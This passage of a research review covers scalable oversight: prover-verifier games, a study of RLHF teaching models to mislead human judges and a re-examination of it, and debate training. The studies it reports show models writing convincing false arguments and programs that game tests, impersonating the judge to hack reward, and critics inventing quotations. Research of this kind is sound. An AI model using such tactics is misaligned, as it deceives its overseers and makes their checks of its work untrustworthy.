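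The same problem affects the comparison between small and large models. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and scored 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. When the judges had accepted a wrong answer without a rationale, adding the rationale exposed the error 60% of the time for Llama and 7% of the time for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek made so few mistakes that half of its score depends on a small number of hard questions, and an error in the answer key could change it noticeably. More capable models also don't always score lower. Llama 4 Maverick was right on 90% of the competition problems and had the highest score of the seven models on them.

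### Rewording and new information

Changing how rationales are presented does not reliably make wrong answers easier to catch. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite rationales as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in fewer words. None of these changes consistently raised the score, and all of them lowered it on grade-school mathematics. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers in which the model had least confidence did not help either. Adding them to every answer worked about as well, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

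These results are compatible with the experiments in which colour-coded steps helped students find errors and those in which wording that matched a model's confidence helped people judge its answers. People read the rationales in those experiments, and the benefit may have come from saving them effort or correcting their tendency to trust a confident tone.

Adding information did raise the score. For mathematics, a model compared each solution with other solutions to the same problem and rewrote it to point out disagreements. If one solution gives the bathroom floor an area of 60 square feet and several others say 50, the rewritten version can point to the step where they diverge. The score rose by two to eight points for all three models tested. This method didn't work reliably on factual questions, where several answers can repeat the same mistake. For these questions, a stronger model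 checked each claim, and the rewriting model added a note beside any claim that the stronger model judged false or couldn't confirm. This raised the score by three to nine points.

A reader can check a note about a wrong calculation by redoing the sum. A note that a historical date is wrong is harder to check, and a judge who rejects the answer because of it may just be trusting the stronger model. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that the rationale has become easier to check.

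### Writing for a weaker checker

Developers can also train models directly to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed what happens without such training by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI, where the researchers worked.

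The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated convincing, but they had to be correct when it played the helpful role and incorrect when it played the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky solutions, and the prover played the next round against it.

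The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects any wrong solution that a similar model could write. In the terms used for human judges, both $q_1$ and $q_0$ should be high, with $q_0$ measured on wrong answers designed to fool the judge. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people could judge these solutions as easily as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

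This is some of the best evidence that training against a model can help people. But people's accuracy in judging the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. That result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is expected, since the game trains the sneaky prover to make subtler mistakes. The method also required knowing the right answers to the training problems. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no clear improvement in people's judgments, also in a flawed pilot. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

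Training a model to write solutions that are easier to check can make it less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. To avoid this, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training a solver for accuracy alone and a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The translation needn't match how the solver found the answer, as long as the weaker system can check every step.

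### Did human feedback teach models to mislead?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged output from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge the answer and could read the story. In the other task, the model wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test.

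The researchers didn't have people score answers during training. They used automatic substitutes for human judgment: a reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments, another trained on general preferences between chatbot responses, and for programs, whether they passed two simple tests. Training made people approve more of the output but hardly changed how often it was correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people caught fewer of the errors:

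| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers rejected before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

Before training, the story model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that people wrote. One program passed every test a person tried but only 27% of the full set. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

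A 2026 re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious faults in the training. The code had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and it had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. When the re-examiners repeated the original training, each of their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

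The re-examination then repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model that could reason before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50% or fallen slightly as the reward rose. With the newer model but the stories shortened again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. Shortening the stories can therefore explain why the model learned so little, but it's not clear that it caused the original pattern.

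The re-examination covered one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. People did catch fewer of the original models' errors after training, but it is unclear whether ordinary training would have the same effect. A rise in accuracy can't settle that, because a model can give fewer wrong answers and still make the remaining ones more convincing. Testing it would require showing people the wrong answers from the corrected models. The original set-up may also resemble a situation that matters for oversight, in which neither the model nor whoever rewards it can tell what is true, but it is a poor guide to training on questions that both can answer.

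### Training with an opponent

Debate is supposed to discourage convincing falsehoods by rewarding an opponent for exposing them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind, with a model as the judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. One model learns to play both Alice, who solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge, a weaker model that doesn't learn during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

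Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, the judge still identified correct answers fairly reliably, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

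The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate made up

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the difference. The researchers consider the stability more important, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Bob's critiques were less encouraging. Some pointed to real gaps in the reasoning, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Bob learned from the reward to attack correct solutions, even when he was instructed to confirm them. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a shorter article also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have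 stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce critics who fool the judge.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob using the true answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Finding the error in a solution was apparently easier than writing an explanation that convinced this judge of it.

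The study also tested a simple form of stepwise oversight, in which the researchers left out Bob and told Alice to write short, numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format left her less capacity for the mathematics. This judge was still fooled, even with the solutions split into small steps.

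Learning to fool a judge may also generalise more easily than learning mathematics, because a trick that works on a judge can work on almost any problem. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the one trained to satisfy the judge lost much less of its ability to satisfy the judge.

No people judged these debates. The researchers see people's role as setting the rules and auditing the results, and they keep only Alice's first solution when the system is in use. The study shows that an opponent can keep a model judge's rewards useful for longer on problems with definite answers, but not that Alice's solutions became easier for people to check. Many of the tricks Alice learned without Bob, such as pretending to be the judge, might not have fooled a person.

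### Checking a critique or taking its word

A critique can give a judge something to verify, or it can serve as testimony. Suppose a program is supposed to find the second-largest number in a list, and a critic says that it fails on the list 5, 5, 3. The judge can verify this by following the program through that list to see what it returns, in which case the critic's honesty doesn't matter. The judge can also treat the critique as testimony, reasoning that a capable critic has found a fault, so the program is probably wrong. The value of that testimony depends on how often the critic is right.

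*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses this distinction to explain when debate helps. In its debates, one model proposes an answer, and a second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the answer is right. Debate beat a single adviser in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the two were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain.

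One of the successful pairings, on programming problems, meets this report's usual test unusually well. The proposer was right 73.7% of the time. Elasky and colleagues give debate's gain as 7.6 points in overall accuracy and 14.3 points in the average of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers. Together, these are enough to find the two changes:

$$0.737\,\Delta q_1 + 0.263\,\Delta q_0 = 7.6, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta q_1 + \Delta q_0) = 14.3.$$

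Error detection rises by about 28 points, and the share of right answers accepted stays almost the same. Few of the rationales given to people have had this effect.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with or without the later exchanges 94–99% of the time. A system could therefore save compute by having a second model check each answer once. Extra rounds may matter more in training. In the DeepMind study, letting Alice reply to Bob helped with a deliberately weakened judge but not with the ordinary one.

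The researchers also reviewed how judges reached their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges checked something themselves in 91–100% of the debates reviewed. In the other two, they checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% with a single adviser to 16–31% with a critic, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said.

Other results suggest that the successful judges also relied heavily on testimony, even if they did some verifying. Their overall scores closely matched the critic's, as they would if the judges were copying it. Elasky and colleagues later found that the successful programming judge's recall (apparently its rate of correct verdicts) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to harder questions, since critics tend to make mistakes on those. But the researchers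 suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better-informed critic's verdicts without checking them. The review couldn't rule this out because it counted checking only in correct verdicts, which leaves out every case where a wrong critic misled the judge.

Accepting the critic's verdict without checking it works reasonably well here because the critic is free to agree with the proposer and is usually right. It would be much riskier with a critic trained to win. When the DeepMind researchers weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.
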